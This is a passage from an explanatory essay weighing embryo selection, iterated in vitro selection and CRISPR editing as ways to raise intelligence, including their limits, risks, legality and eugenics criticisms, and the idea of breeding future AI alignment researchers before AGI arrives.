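| Gusev's limit | 0.37 | 6 points |
| Herasight, corrected | 0.46 | 7.5 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 11.5 points |

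Most of the disagreement between Gusev and Herasight disappears if neither corrects for the short test. A realistic gain today is therefore about 6 or 7 points for a couple with ten healthy embryos. Most couples have fewer embryos and would gain less, and not every embryo leads to a birth. Families whose ancestors came from outside Europe would also gain less, because researchers built the scores mainly from the DNA of people with European ancestry. In an American sample, Herasight's score kept about 66% of its predictive strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans.

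Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares Nucleus's broader promises to those of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, because there is no definitive set of genetic markers for intelligence. The comparison seems too harsh on the calculations, since a genetic score can be useful on average without such a set. It is a fairer criticism of the marketing if customers end up expecting a particular child to be 14 points cleverer.

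For alignment research, the important effect is on the number of people with extraordinary ability. If selection raised the average IQ of 100,000 couples' children by 7.5 points without changing the spread, about 23 of the children would have an IQ above 160, instead of about 3. This small shift in the average produces a sevenfold increase because the bell curve is so thin at its edges. But that is only 20 more people, and most of them would probably choose other careers.

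### A hundred standard deviations

Hsu had much larger changes in mind. He estimated that improving every relevant place in the genome at once would raise intelligence by roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. Coin tosses show where such a number can come from. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and each comes in a better and a worse form, equally common. Everyone has two copies of each, so a person's genes are like 20,000 tosses in which heads is the better form. The average is 10,000 heads, with a standard deviation of

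√20,000 / 2 ≈ 71

Someone with all heads would have 10,000 more than average, or about 141 standard deviations. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, that equals 100 standard deviations of IQ itself, or 1,500 points.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each variant has the same effect in a person who already has thousands of the others. Researchers have found this to be roughly true up to about two standard deviations from the average, but nobody has data at 20, let alone 100. The same reasoning applied to height gives a man 100 standard deviations above average, or nearly 8 metres tall. He couldn't stand up, because he would weigh about 85 times as much as an average man, on bones with only 19 times the cross-section.

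Animal breeding gives some support to both sides. Modern meat chickens grow to more than four times the weight of 1950s chickens of the same age, so selection can push a trait far beyond its earlier range. Many of these birds also have bad legs and weak hearts. An IQ of 1,000 isn't a meaningful score, because IQ ranks people against one another and there would be nobody to rank such a person against.

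Benson-Tilsen has a more modest aim, to let parents have children with an expected IQ of about 175. Only about one person in 3.5 million scores that high, but such people can be healthy, so this aim is much less extreme. An IQ of 175 is still 75 points above average, ten times the gain from using today's best genetic score to choose one embryo from ten.

Repeating the selection could produce larger gains. A laboratory would pick the best embryo, grow stem cells from it, turn them into eggs or sperm, and combine these with sex cells from another selected embryo. The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls this "in vitro eugenics". Each round would replace a human generation, so several generations of selection might fit into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom thought the method could enable very large changes if it worked in people. Scientists have bred healthy mice from eggs made out of stem cells,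 but doing this safely with human cells remains one of the main problems.

Ten rounds would add up to less than 75 points, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. Crossing close relatives would also bring out harmful mutations, so the laboratory would need embryos from many couples. The scores would get less accurate too. Many of the variants in a score don't affect intelligence themselves but are usually inherited with a nearby variant that does, and every round of reproduction separates some of these pairs.

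The scores may also contain deeper errors. Gusev discusses a UK Biobank study of cognitive ability in which variants linked to higher ability in people who inherited them tended to be linked to lower ability in people when only their parents carried them. Gusev doubts that the genes work in opposite directions and suspects some hidden distortion in the data. Such an error might matter little when parents choose between ten siblings, but it could grow much larger over ten rounds of selection.

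### Editing genes

A scientist could use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to change variants instead of choosing among those the parents have. In the coin-toss model, turning one tail into a head adds about 0.15 IQ points, so a gain of 15 points would take about 100 changes, all in the right places.

Finding the right places to edit is difficult for the same reason that scores lose accuracy. In Scientific American's *Can CRISPR–Cas9 Boost Intelligence?*, the geneticist James Lee says that editing could in principle raise an embryo's expected intelligence considerably, but that scientists have no reliable way to tell which variants cause the effect and which are just nearby. Choosing between embryos doesn't require this knowledge, because an embryo inherits nearby variants together, but editing a variant that doesn't cause the effect achieves nothing.

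The psychologist Steven Pinker adds in the same article that the effects are small, that nobody knows which variants have harmful side effects, and that the safety barriers are probably too high. Small risks add up quickly when there are many edits. If each change had a 1% chance of doing serious damage, an embryo with 100 changes would have only a 37% chance of escaping it:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So editing is a poor way to raise intelligence today, though it may work well for a disease caused by a single known mutation. Better tools could reduce the damage per edit, and larger studies could identify more of the genetic causes of intelligence. Neither would show whether hundreds of changes made together in one person would have the same effects as they do separately across many people.

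### Safety, law and fairness

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine opposes even the simplest of these methods, polygenic testing of embryos. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) calls the testing unproven, says clinics should not offer it even for diseases, and rules out its use for traits such as intelligence. Couples who would not otherwise need IVF would have to accept its cost and medical risks. Couples already using IVF might reject healthy embryos over small differences in a score and end up without a child.

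Selecting for intelligence might also select for other traits. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by one of Karavani's co-authors, warns that a genetic tendency to higher IQ is correlated with risks of autism and anorexia. Herasight found no increase in autistic symptoms among American children with high scores on its own test. That result is reassuring about autism, but it covers only children.

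The law differs between methods and countries. Parents in the United States may select embryos for intelligence, while British law lets clinics select embryos to avoid serious genetic conditions, but not to raise IQ. Many countries forbid doctors to edit embryos that will become children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

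Critics also object to the aim. In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) applies that word to a service that ranks embryos this way. Twentieth-century eugenicists sterilised people by force, and defenders of embryo selection reply that they want parents to choose for themselves. That difference is important, but parents may not feel free to refuse if everyone around them is selecting embryos. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of Americans surveyed were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked to choose between two embryos, respondents avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

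Wealthy families would benefit first. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some are already paying for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be widely available, partly for this reason and partly because broad access would make it harder for a small group to misuse it.

The plan to raise alignment researchers also depends on children who can't agree to it, and parents who paid for a future genius may push their child towards that life. ASRM worries that parents will steer children according to their scores. This would be hard to avoid entirely in a programme meant to produce people for a particular job.

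### Twenty years of growing up

An enhanced child born in 2027 would be ready to do research in about 2050. By then, according to most forecasts made in late 2026, AGI will have existed for years. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this problem in his *FAQ* (2026), saying that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years.

He gives two replies. The first is that people shouldn't be so confident about the date. He thinks current systems mostly copy skills from human work and remain poor at learning from few examples and at coming up with good new concepts. They are poor at learning from few examples, but the proofs that AI systems found in late 2026 make it harder to believe that they are poor at coming up with good new concepts, at least in mathematics.

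His other reply is that a small chance of a late AGI is enough to make the work worthwhile. Suppose that each year brings a probability *h* that AGI arrives and kills everyone, and that enhanced people would end the danger completely after 50 years. If faster research let them do so after 40 years instead, the chance of catastrophe would fall by

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

With *h* at 5% a year, the benefit is 12.9% − 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. That rate puts the median arrival of AGI about 14 years away, close to Ege Erdil's estimate for full automation. But the benefit depends heavily on the rate. At 10% it is about 1 point, which would still help humanity greatly. At 20%, which puts the median about three years away, it is only about 0.01 points.

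The formula also assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed, and that research now could bring this forward by ten years. If they had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the 5 points would become 1. These assumptions are very uncertain, so the calculation is a reason for some people to work on the subject, but not evidence that the plan will work.

Benson-Tilsen agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the plan makes most sense if governments first stop the race to build AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race, and would need years or decades. Benson-Tilsen asks what a pause would be for if nobody used it to prepare a lasting solution. It's a good question, but the time could also go to interpretability research, better tests and work by ordinary researchers with AI assistants, all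 of which could start at once.

Making adults smarter would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults can consent. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to do this if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that, he doubts that adult methods would be faster. Geneticists can learn from the natural differences among billions of people, but researchers have no comparable record of experiments on adult brains. Each experiment might take months or years to show a result, and adult brains have already lost much of their childhood flexibility. Drugs, implants and transplanted cells also have to get past the skull or the blood-brain barrier. He knows of no method for adults that researchers have strong reason to expect to work soon.
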